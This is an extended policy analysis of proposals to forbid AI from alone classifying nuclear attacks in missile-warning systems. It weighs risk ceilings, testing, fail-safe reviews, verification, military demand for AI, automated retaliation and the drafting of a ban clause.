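Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on security and emerging technology, shares much of the worry behind a ban in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). He notes that a leader can be in the loop and still know only what an automated warning chain has supplied, and that people tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias.

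Lin also considers the false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer. He argues that an AI system integrating all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic tape contains everything the sensors would show. Recognizing the mistake took someone who could look beyond that data. His argument assumes that the AI system would have had no other source of information.

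Lin nevertheless does not propose a treaty. The first of his five principles is that humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control. He prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to "in the loop" because they direct attention to what the person actually does. His second principle is that states should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture, since a false warning is most dangerous to a country that might launch under attack.

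His third principle is that states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in nuclear forces, because they could not verify them. The fourth, which follows from the third, is that each state can still reduce the risks from its own use of AI. The fifth is that AI can sometimes strengthen human control. Software could flag warning signs about people who handle nuclear weapons, for example, or recognize authorized staff by the way they walk.

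To guide self-restraint, Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. He does not apply the full list to threat characterization, but applying it distinguishes fairly well between using AI as a filter and relying on it alone to classify threats.

| Condition for lower risk | AI that filters or fuses sensor data | AI as sole classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | No, if it hides a real missile | No |
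| Companies are pursuing something similar | Partly, in image and signal processing | Hardly |
| People have time to review the output | For some of it | Very little |
| Testers can compare the output with known facts | Yes, for ordinary launches | Not for a real attack |
| The system still works without the AI | Yes, if the older software stays | Only if trained staff stay |
| Something independent can limit the harm | Yes, a later human assessment | Little besides the president's own doubts |

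Lin considers tasks that involve judging intent inherently risky for AI, and deciding whether a launch is an attack partly involves judging intent. By his test, a careful government would avoid using AI as the sole classifier even if no treaty required it to.

Lin disagrees with Saltini and Pan about measurement. He calls his six conditions incommensurate, meaning that they can't be weighed on a common scale, and asks policymakers to consider them together. Saltini and Pan want the assessment to produce a single figure. A government could apply Lin's list immediately, whereas a credible event tree for Saltini and Pan's approach would take years of research. But Lin's list sets no threshold for approval, so an official who wanted a new system could emphasize the conditions it met.

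### Testing and independent review

The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes how a government might collect the missing evidence. Several US defense and nuclear agencies would write a common framework for assessing AI in NC3 and warhead maintenance. The Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would then carry it out. Testers would measure how often a model produces fabricated information under realistic conditions, using data similar to what it would process in service, some of it highly sensitive. They would also watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, and would attack the system and its operators together to see how both responded.

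The tests on tired operators matter most for threat characterization. They could measure how often a person catches a planted error, a probability in the event tree that engineers can't calculate. But the memo sets no maximum failure rate, so even after a system had gone through every test, officials could still have to decide whether the results were good enough.

Su and colleagues also favor standards for testing and evaluation, and suggest that national regulators sort military AI by level of risk, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian systems. They consider blanket prohibitions on capabilities unlikely, because states would have to give up a possible strategic advantage. They propose regulating behavior instead, on the model of the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on preventing incidents at sea. That model fits threat characterization poorly, because all the relevant behavior takes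 place inside a command center, where the other side can't observe it as it can the movements of ships and drones. However, Su and colleagues do recommend an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they consider a realistic near-term goal, partly because no state is thought to operate one yet.

A checklist is a less demanding form of self-restraint. The European Leadership Network (2024) drew up a framework that combines open-ended questions for finding risks in NC3 with training, recommended practices and unilateral pledges. Its value depends on whether officials answer the questions honestly, and on whether anyone outside their chain of command sees the answers.

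Nuclear fail-safe reviews aim to provide independent scrutiny. They periodically examine a country's nuclear systems for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* stresses that they require no agreement between states. The United States finished one in 2024, two years after Congress ordered it. NTI and its partners have since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that take AI into account. These would include the intelligence and decision-support tools outside the command system that could shape a warning.

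The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) suggests that reviewers check whether anyone could corrupt the data or the outputs, whether responsibility remains clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It also recommends that states repeat the reviews as the technology changes. A review that approved a warning system in 2024 would reveal little about the same system after several new models were added.

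Williams warns that earlier reviews rested on assumptions that may no longer hold, including that engineers can adequately test and validate the technology. If she is right, risk ceilings and test programs have the same problem, because they rely on the same assumption. Most of the fail-safe measures that NTI lists as examples are also fixed rules and devices. Under the two-person rule, no single person can launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, however reliable that person has proved to be. A reviewer could reasonably recommend a similar rule for classifiers.

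### What a ban could miss

A state could obey a ban and still raise the risk of a mistaken launch. It could keep one officer who must judge the evidence before any report of an attack goes forward, but cut the rest of the crew, halve the time for review, feed more AI-generated intelligence into the officer's briefing and put more missiles on alert. Saltini and Pan have this kind of compliance in mind when they warn that human-control pledges without a measured limit provide "little more than an illusion of safety."

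A ban would be harder to defend if a machine working alone proved less error-prone than a human crew. The ban is meant to prevent war by mistake, but it would outlaw the machine and leave the crew's more dangerous procedure legal, however badly the crew performed. People who care about the outcome have no reason to prefer human error to machine error.

This second objection works only if someone can show that the machine is safer. Testers cannot try a classifier on a real large attack, so the objection is sound in principle but weakest at the one step that the narrow ban covers.

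A state could obey any rule on paper while risk rises, but a ceiling on risk may be easier to satisfy this way than a ban. The estimate of how often operators miss an error is uncertain, so a ministry that wanted a new system could assume they miss one in a hundred instead of one in ten. That would cut the calculated risk tenfold without changing anything in the warning center. Compliance with a ban depends on whether a person judged the evidence before the report went out, which is a question of fact, although the quality of that judgment is harder to establish.

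### Promises that no one can inspect

Cold War arms control relied on objects that satellites could see, such as missile silos and submarines under construction. Lin points out that nothing comparable reveals what a computer is doing. Inspectors would have to see the code actually running on it, and he thinks a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. He concludes that any international limit on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable." Even an honest state would have good reason to keep inspectors out, because anyone who learned how its classifier worked would also learn how to fool it.

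A state could cheat on a ban, but it could also break one gradually without anyone deciding to. A software update might start ranking tracks before officers see them, or officers might stop opening the raw data because the machine is nearly always right. Outside observers would see the same building, staff and shift schedule. The country's own leaders might not notice the change either, which is one reason for regular fail-safe reviews.

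Saltini and Pan argue that states should agree on broad safety goals partly because specific rules about AI would be so hard to verify. But a ceiling on probability would be hard to verify too, since a rival would need the code, the test results, the staffing records and the event tree with all its assumptions. The difficulty of verification is therefore no reason to prefer a ceiling to a ban, though it is a reason for self-restraint, which doesn't depend on knowing what anyone else does.

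States have nonetheless made nuclear promises that they could not verify. In January 1994, presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by May 30 their countries would no longer aim strategic missiles at any target. The announcement, recorded in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), said the two countries would stop operating nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries." Britain and Russia made a similar pledge that February, as the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997) recounts, and China and Russia followed later in the year.

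According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States removed the targeting information from three of its four types of missiles. The computers in the fourth, the older Minuteman III, needed a constant reference point, so the Air Force set them to targets in the open ocean. Russia's changes are less certain. Blair (1997), in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, told a congressional subcommittee that the Russian military had put its missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in their memory. Russia could restore those targets in ten seconds, and the United States could re-aim its own missiles just as fast.

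The pledge included no means of verification. In a 1997 House debate, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, Representative Curt Weldon complained that Clinton had told audiences at least 130 times that Russian missiles no longer pointed at Americans. Weldon added that the Pentagon had already reported to Congress that it could not verify this. Ron Dellums opposed Weldon's amendment on technical grounds but agreed with him on the substance.

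The agreement's benefits were small and uneven. The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, a 1994 commentary, judged that it made accidental nuclear war less likely, even though outsiders couldn't confirm compliance. Blair agreed only about American missiles, which would fall into the ocean if launched by mistake. He testified that a Russian missile launched by accident would automatically switch back to its wartime target. If Blair was right, the agreement gave Russia some protection from an American accident but gave the United States almost none from a Russian one. It also did nothing about false warnings. A president who believed that an attack was under way would re-aim the missiles and fire them, with a delay of only a few seconds.

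Detargeting shows that rivals will make a promise they can't verify when keeping it requires little of them. It is much weaker evidence that such promises reduce risk, and Clinton's speeches show how a politician can exaggerate what they achieve. A ban on sole classifiers could turn out the same way. If only a software setting kept a human in the process, a state could change it in a crisis as quickly as it could re-aim a missile. A ban would be harder to reverse if it required displays of unprocessed data and crews trained to read them. A government could still ignore those crews, but one that had never trained any couldn't produce them during a crisis.

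The incentive to cheat is also weaker than in most arms control. Hiding extra warheads gives a state an advantage over its rival, but secretly letting software judge attacks alone gains it a few minutes at most and, if the software is unreliable, raises its risk of starting a war by mistake. Because the rule would mainly protect the state that follows it, each state might keep it without proof that the other was doing so. This reasoning fails for a government convinced that its software is better than its officers, or that a rival's first strike would leave officers no time to judge the attack.

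### Combining a ban with a ceiling

Many people who favor testing also accept some fixed limits. In a 2023 report for the European Leadership Network, Saltini proposed a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into NC3 until states agreed on a comprehensive framework for assessing them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a meeting of more than 60 specialists from government, industry and research. Its policy options include clear limits on AI in launch-related functions and a testing regime specific to nuclear systems. The summary classes early warning as monitoring, where participants saw workable ways to reduce the risks, but treats decision support as a potentially extreme risk. It doesn't specify which of these categories includes threat characterization.

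Reactor regulation also combines the two approaches. Saltini and Pan note that US regulators kept some fixed requirements because they could not always define a measurable standard of performance. The regulators also still require layers of backup that are unlikely to fail together. Judging whether a nuclear attack is under way is a strong candidate for the same treatment, since nobody can measure the error rate that matters most. A state could forbid automated systems from classifying a threat alone and apply a risk ceiling, or at least a test program, to everything else in the warning chain. That would include the human procedure, which a ban by itself would leave unexamined.

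The two rules would conflict if a state claimed that a classifier working alone met the ceiling, because the ban would still forbid a system that the ceiling allowed. Governments that wanted both rules would have to agree in advance on what evidence could lift the ban and who would examine it. Without that agreement, the ban might outlast the reasons for it. Any state allowed to judge its own evidence in secret could declare its classifier safe and switch it on.

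## What armed forces want from AI in warning, and what a ban would cost them

Armed forces would have to carry out a government's ban on sole classifiers, and officers would weigh it against the AI they hope to buy. Since 2024, US commanders have described in some detail how they want AI to speed up processing, reduce false tracks and combine many sensors' data into one picture. The narrow ban would allow all of these uses. The harder cases are missile defense, automated retaliation and the possibility that software will one day judge attacks better than officers do.

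### What commanders have asked for

Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in an October 2024 talk that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools," according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). In a November talk he said, as an example, that after hearing what a president wanted done, he would rather promise options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He also hoped AI would speed up work on intelligence products and on the status of his own forces.

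The large savings in Cotton's example come from planning, so a ban on letting AI alone judge an attack would not reduce them.

Adm. Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, talks more about warning. He wants to turn "data advantage" into "decision advantage," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025). At an intelligence conference in August 2026, covered in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he said that the United States must fuse space-based sensors with intelligence sources to detect threats better. He argued that AI could flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, leaving more time to warn leaders, but that it would not replace people in key decisions. He also admitted that the country was "not where we need to be yet" in getting new technology into use.

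In the same speech, Correll said that the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning and command would have "a profound, possibly existential advantage." He did not mention a ban, but an officer who believes this has a reason to resist any rule that might slow his side.

TWZ also reported on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers in 2025. Maj. Gen. Ty Neuman, who directs plans and requirements at Air Force Global Strike Command, said the United States would lose if it didn't consider AI. He called speed "probably the most critical thing." His main example was communications, where AI could pick the fastest and safest route for an order from the president to the forces that would carry it out, when some routes might be compromised. Col. Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI for predictive maintenance and for analyzing cybersecurity trends,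 and thought testing and oversight could reduce the risks.

Neuman nevertheless insisted on a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and people may not be able to tell from the output that the data is corrupt. He wanted that person to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right." This reasoning applies at least as well to a report of incoming missiles as to an outgoing order. Lt. Gen. Andrew Gebara, also on the panel, gave the more familiar assurance that a human, the president, will always decide whether to use the weapon.

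None of these officers asked for a machine that judges an attack alone, and none discussed a ban on one. Commanders' speeches are also a poor guide to opinion in the ranks, and a survey would be much better evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop where some participants proposed studying how service members view AI, which suggests that they knew of little research on the question. Some participants thought that older national leaders would be slow to trust AI, while others thought that leaders accept it more readily than the people below them.

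### A request for automated alerts

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has gone further than the commanders. In September 2026 it asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine," which would turn scattered data into a constantly updated view of space and missile threats. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports. It would display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two. Bidders should show that their products detect, characterize and attribute events faster and more accurately than existing systems.

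Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop, or "automated workflows." The software would also pass its results directly to other machines that help run command and control. Of the official American requests and statements described here, this comes closest to a request for a sole classifier.

Peck presents the project as a missile defense tool and does not mention nuclear warning. An automated workflow might do nothing more dangerous than point another sensor at a suspicious object. But a program that can characterize a launch and send the result onward without a person involved would be easy to connect to the nuclear warning system later. This is an inference from the design, and no official has announced such a plan for this project.

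In a request for software to link the Space Force's 13 mission deltas, or operational units, the Defense Innovation Unit complains that each mission system has its own controls. Operators therefore have to coordinate by hand, which it says creates "a critical lag" that adversaries with AI could exploit. Linking the systems would not by itself break a ban, since a shared network can carry a human assessment as quickly as a machine's.

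### Fewer false tracks

Northrop Grumman, the defense contractor, provides the clearest example of machine learning in missile warning. The infrared satellites in geostationary orbit produced some 1,200 false alarms for each real missile launch, according to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. If Northrop's software removes 80 percent of them, about 240 remain. These false alarms are false tracks at the satellite ground stations, not false warnings to a president, but a person or a machine still has to dismiss each one.

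Better satellites will make false tracks a bigger problem. John Stengel, who runs the Northrop business that makes the software, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors pick up more of them. He described machine learning as a way to help "the human in the loop." The software learns from real-world data, and Northrop wants it never to discard a real missile's track.

Besides the 80 percent figure, a buyer needs to know how many real launches the software discards, because a filter that discarded every track would remove all the false ones.

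In January 2024 Northrop hoped to deliver the software in early 2025, according to Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024). Reim also gave 2025 as the date for operational use at the ground stations. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* web page lists the product, but it is unclear whether Space Force crews now use it. If they do, the narrow ban would let them continue using it, because a person still judges the remaining tracks.

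### How much AI is already in the system

Public accounts disagree about the use of AI in nuclear command and control. The 30 participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop, including some from the executive branch and Congress, broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of it, mainly early warning and signal processing. Seven months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

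Part of the difference probably comes from how "AI" is defined. The workshop used a broad definition that included "classic AI," meaning programs that follow rules people have written, such as software that fuses data from several command centers for tactical early warning. Participants thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning as well, but they did not know whether it was considering generative AI. Warning centers have run rule-based software since the Cold War, and Shanahan may not count it as AI. Agahi avoids the argument by calling the existing systems "semi-automated."

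It is also unclear which systems count as part of NC3. Northrop designed its machine-learning filter for the ground stations of the main missile-warning satellites. If those stations are part of NC3, the Space Force did plan to put machine learning in NC3. Shanahan could reply that the filter is in a sensor network next to NC3, where he expected AI to be used anyway.

More recent evidence points to slow progress. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in June that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The workshop's participants attributed the delay to much of the US system being too old to run modern AI. The Federation of American Scientists, in its policy memo on risk assessment, expects early-warning sensors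 and decision-support tools to come first.

These accounts are mostly consistent if rule-based programs do the routine work today and machine learning is being introduced first in the filters. None of them describes a machine that already assesses an attack on its own. A US ban adopted now would therefore mostly forbid something that nobody has yet said they want.

### The case for leaving forces free

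Better warning systems make nuclear war less likely, and AI may be the best way to improve them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argued that AI could reduce nuclear risk, if states used it properly, by improving early warning and making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) set out the optimists' reasoning that faster processing could mean fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks, which would make a surprise strike less tempting.

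The most direct argument against the ban itself is that it could leave the president less time to decide, for the sake of a human check that might add nothing. Suppose a crew needs two minutes to judge a warning and a proven classifier needs five seconds. If a submarine attack leaves ten minutes for everything before the launch sequence, the classifier would save almost a fifth of that time.

New weapons strengthen the case for automation. Congress's audit agency, GAO (2026), reports that today's warning satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track the hypersonic weapons that rivals are designing. In response, the Pentagon has committed nearly $11 billion to a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, compared with six in the existing geostationary fleet. A satellite in low orbit passes quickly over any one place, so the network would have to match each missile's track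 from one satellite to the next, which people could not do by hand.

The narrow ban would allow armed forces to use sensor fusion. Faster classification would not fully solve the problem of hypersonic weapons. Once a ballistic missile's motor stops, its path shows roughly where it will land, but a glide weapon can turn, so its target may stay uncertain for much of the flight. Until there is evidence of where the weapon is going, a machine's five-second report of the target would be as much a guess as a person's.

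Missile defense is a stronger case for machine-speed judgment. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, considers AI necessary to counter the speed and maneuverability of new missiles. In late 2025 and early 2026 it signed 20 agreements with 12 companies for space-based interceptors. Some of these interceptors would hit a missile during the few minutes its motor burns, and they need part of that time to reach it, leaving less time to decide whether to fire. Senior US officers also see a key role for AI in running Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

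Mistakenly firing an interceptor at a foreign space launch could cause a serious crisis, but a false report of a large attack could start a nuclear war. A ban could therefore consistently allow automatic judgment in missile defense and forbid it in nuclear warning. But the two systems may share software, so any exception for missile defense would need careful wording. In his replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll wrote that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome's requirements, including those for threat warning and attack assessment.

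The time gained may also be smaller than it looks. A War on the Rocks article on preventing inadvertent nuclear war suggests that AI might add only incremental improvements to an already advanced warning system. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that AI analysis could instead encourage leaders to decide faster and so speed up the whole crisis. A president who doubted a machine's assessment would also ask an officer whether the attack was real, which would use up most of the time saved.

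Governments can gain time in other ways. The workshop's participants pointed out that changing doctrine might gain as much time as AI with less risk, and that no one in the US government had a method for comparing the two. An obvious change would be to lower the alert levels of land-based missiles. Correll told the senators that he opposed this because he regards the missiles' readiness as essential to deterrence.

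### Automated retaliation

A small minority wants machines to go beyond warning. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." They reasoned that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones could destroy the US command system before it could order a reply. They also argued that a rival would have less to gain from striking first if it knew that retaliation would follow automatically.

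The idea has a Soviet precedent, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. A person still had to take the last step, but the attack was identified by the machine, and the official might have had no other source of information. A ban on sole classifiers could therefore cover such a system even though its operators could truthfully say that a human controlled the launch.

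The Soviet Perimeter system was designed to detect nuclear explosions, which are much harder to mistake than the heat of a distant missile's motor. A system that retaliated on warning alone would have to rely on its classification of missiles in flight. Any fully automatic retaliation system needs an automated determination that an attack is under way, so a ban on such determinations would also rule out automated retaliation.

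Serving commanders publicly reject automating nuclear use. Cotton said that Strategic Command would never have a machine like the one that takes control of the US arsenal in the film *WarGames*. Schwartz and Horowitz find that very few scholars favor automating nuclear use, and that nearly all, including the optimists, see a substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

### Would automation make nuclear threats more effective?

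Some governments may also want automation to make their nuclear threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Thomas Schelling, the Cold War strategist, compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether giving a computer control of a nuclear launch would have the same effect.

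Three survey experiments in Britain used a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin first warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, without mentioning nuclear weapons. In two versions, he also explicitly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets at the first sign of such an attack. In one of these, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence has confirmed that this AI system is on.

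The first study, in September 2023, recruited 800 members of the public. Everyone answered questions after reading the vague warning, and then about half read each explicit version. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for using missiles and strike aircraft fell from 54 to 45 percent.

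Automation added to the threat's effect. People who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20 percent, against 10.9 percent). Compared with an explicit threat under human control, the automated version did not significantly raise people's general sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending.

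The first study's wording favored a large difference because Schwartz and Horowitz told participants outright that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. They removed that line for a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. They used the milder wording again in October 2024 with 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both explicit versions in random order. All three studies gave at least some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or more effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call it "somewhat inconsistent." Members of the public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the members of Parliament did not.

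In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that states may be tempted to build such systems for coercion, though the researchers do not recommend doing so. The experiments also differ from a real crisis because participants read a short text and were assured that the system was switched on, which a real government would find hard to prove.

The most important limit on applying the results to the proposed ban is that the computer in the scenario both classified the attack and launched the weapon. The automatic launch prevents a leader from backing down. A classifier that only reported an attack to Putin would leave him that option, so the results give little reason to think that automated characterization alone has any value as a threat. They do point to a type of government that would reject the ban openly. A state that wanted to coerce others with an automatic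 system would have to advertise it, because a secret system would not frighten anyone.

### Minutes of review

Cotton, Correll and the panelists did not estimate the drawbacks of a ban, so these have to be worked out from how warning operates. Human review takes time, and the same delay matters more when the missile is closer. The table assumes that review takes two minutes, roughly the time the fictional sergeant at Buckley had, and that the president wants to launch before the warheads arrive.

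| Missile flight time | Time left after a five-minute launch sequence | Share used by a two-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, from Russian territory | 25 minutes | 8% |
| 15 minutes, from a submarine | 10 minutes | 20% |
| 9 minutes, the shortest of the 1980s estimates for a submarine | 4 minutes | 50% |

In the last case, the review would take two of the four minutes available, but the schedule would hardly work without it either. Detection, communication and the decision to start a nuclear war would all have to fit into those four minutes, and skipping the review would still not leave enough time for a considered choice.

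A ban would initially add almost no time to warning in the United States, because NORAD's commander already makes the formal assessment. Missile threat assessment is also one of Strategic Command's six assigned responsibilities. A country that had already automated the assessment would lose the minutes it had saved.

A machine could start phoning people to join a conference as soon as it detected a launch, while a crew examined the evidence. As long as the machine's alert was not presented to leaders as a judgment about the threat, the crew's review would delay them only by the time it took beyond the phone calls.

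### People on every shift

A post staffed day and night requires 8,760 hours of work a year. If one person can stand watch for about 1,750 hours after leave, illness and training, each post requires five people, and ten extra posts across the warning network would require 50. Employing them would cost little compared with $11 billion for satellites, and the US system already has crews on duty around the clock.

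Keeping those people good at the job would be harder. Workshop participants worried that operators who rely on machines lose their own skills and may panic if the machine fails. Crews now get constant practice at telling missiles from noise because there is so much noise. If Northrop's filter removes four-fifths of it, their shifts will be easier but they will get less practice. To keep human assessment meaningful, a force would have to replace the lost practice with exercises, including some in which the AI is wrong, and fund them every year.

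### Options given up

A ban may disadvantage armed forces most in the future, if a classifier becomes more accurate than a crew. A force under the ban could still use the classifier to advise officers, but could not let it report without them. Its reports would be slower than fully automated ones, and less accurate whenever an officer overruled a correct classification. How long these losses lasted would depend on how hard the ban was to amend.

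The ban would also affect the design of equipment that forces will keep for decades. Participants in the workshop said that US modernization of NC3 was still at an early stage in 2025, and they saw a chance to decide where AI belongs before contractors build it in. Designing a console that shows an analyst the underlying sensor data is fairly cheap at that stage. Adding one later to a network built around machine-to-machine messages could require rebuilding much of the network. Officers who expect a ban eventually would therefore be better off getting it early, though any who expect to prevent one have a reason to wait.

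### Exposure to a rival that cheats

Military planners will ask what happens if they comply with the ban and a rival secretly breaks it. The rival would learn of an attack a few minutes sooner, which would make its missiles harder to destroy on the ground. That would hurt the complying state only if it was planning to strike first. The rival's software doesn't affect the complying state's ability to retaliate, which depends on its own warning and on submarines and other forces that can survive an attack.

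The greater danger is that the rival's classifier makes a mistake. A false alarm could lead the rival to launch missiles at a country that had complied with the ban. Copying the rival would not reduce that risk, and it would add a second classifier that could falsely report an attack by the rival.

Speed could matter more in a conventional war or in missile defense, where a side that classifies targets faster may shoot down more of them. Correll's "existential advantage" is most plausible there, and a ban limited to nuclear attack assessment would still allow most of that competition. Fear of cheating could do damage even if cheating itself would not. Workshop participants warned that states may assume the worst about each other and come to believe that a rival has connected its early-warning system directly to its weapons. A government that believed this might put its own forces on higher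 alert, whether or not the rival had automated anything.

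## How a ban would have to be worded

A few words in a ban would determine how much it would burden armed forces and how much danger it would remove. The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any treaty or proposal.

An illustrative ban could read: "States may use AI to filter and combine nuclear warning data, but may not rely on AI alone to classify an attack. A qualified person must judge the evidence before any report that an attack is under way, or of its size, reaches a decision-maker."

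The first sentence states the principle, and the second gives officials a test for a particular message. Most of the important words are ambiguous, and some readings would let a machine judge an attack on its own.

### What the terms would have to mean

A drafter has to choose whether "AI" means machine learning or any software. Ordinary software already sorts the first alerts in the US system, as Saltini and colleagues describe. A ban limited to machine learning would still allow such software to judge an attack, and a state could evade the ban by converting a trained model into a long list of fixed rules. Covering all software closes both gaps. The clause's second sentence already covers all software, because it applies to every unjudged report, whatever produced it. This wording also avoids a long argument over what AI means. Russia (2026) told the UN in June that states still need to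 agree on a definition, and that discussing prohibitions before then would be premature.

The word "classify" is too broad, because a warning system classifies events at every stage, when it separates missiles from noise, one missile type from another, and attacks from tests. Banning all of this would outlaw the filters that the clause permits. The definition should cover only the verdicts on which a leader acts, and it should depend on what the recipient learns. A president who received a message listing 40 tracks and predicted impacts in Montana and North Dakota would conclude that the country was under attack, even if the message didn't contain the word "attack."

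In its weakest sense, "sole classifier" means that nothing else contributes to the verdict. A state could evade a ban on sole classifiers in this sense by adding a second algorithm, or an officer who reads the machine's conclusion aloud. The ban should depend on whether anyone has judged the evidence separately, however many machines and people relay the result. The second sentence of the clause covers this, so a drafter could delete "sole classifier" with little loss.

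"Size" could mean the number of missiles or the number of warheads, and one missile can carry several warheads. The total also changes from minute to minute as radars pick up more objects. Under the clause as it stands, a person has to judge each new total as a fresh report. A drafter could instead define size in bands, such as one missile, a few, dozens or hundreds, because a president's choices differ greatly between three missiles and 300 but hardly at all between 300 and 310. A person would judge the first estimate and any later change of band, and software would update the exact figure.

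The clause also omits the attacker's identity. Once an officer had confirmed an attack, an automated system could identify the country whose submarine had fired and send that identification to the president with no further check. A mistake could send retaliation to the wrong country, so the clause should list "origin" as well as "size." Likely targets are harder to include, because nobody could recalculate the impact points by hand in time.

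"Judge" is the hardest term to define. Diplomats in Geneva have debated a similar idea for years in talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets without an operator's intervention. The chair of those talks asked whether people might exercise judgment indirectly, before a weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, engineers who set an alert threshold five years ago could claim to have judged tonight's evidence. The negotiators' draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), addresses a related loophole by counting a weapon as autonomous even if a person set the parameters of its targets. A warning clause could similarly require a judgment of the particular event, made after the sensors detected it.

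The person also needs the means to judge what the machine has inferred. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, propose that people who use AI advice in war must be "in a position to assess the veracity" of such inferences. A rule needs to require this ability as well as the act described in the model clause, because an officer may sign a report without being able to judge it, or may be able to judge it but fail to do so.

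If "decision-maker" means only the president, generals could receive a machine's unchecked assessment, raise the alert level and brief the president as if the attack were confirmed. If it means everyone who acts on a warning, it includes the analyst who is supposed to check the machine, and the clause would forbid showing that analyst the machine's report. A better definition would cover anyone who can order or recommend nuclear use, or change the readiness of nuclear forces, except the people assigned to judge the evidence. It should also cover committees such as those in India, where a political council under the prime minister heads the command authority and an executive council supports it.

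The clause covers only reports to human decision-makers, so it would not stop a classifier from sending its output to another program that puts missiles on higher alert.

### Why a filter is also a classifier

Discarding a signal in effect classifies it as not a missile, and no one reviews that classification unless the crew looks for it. The clause nevertheless treats filtering as harmless preparation and classification as the dangerous step.

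A human check after the filter can therefore catch false alarms but not missiles that the filter has wrongly discarded, because officers never see the discarded tracks and the filter alone classifies them. Suppose a filter wrongly discards 1 percent of real missiles, and officers wrongly dismiss 2 percent of the real ones they see. Together they miss almost 3 percent (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0298).

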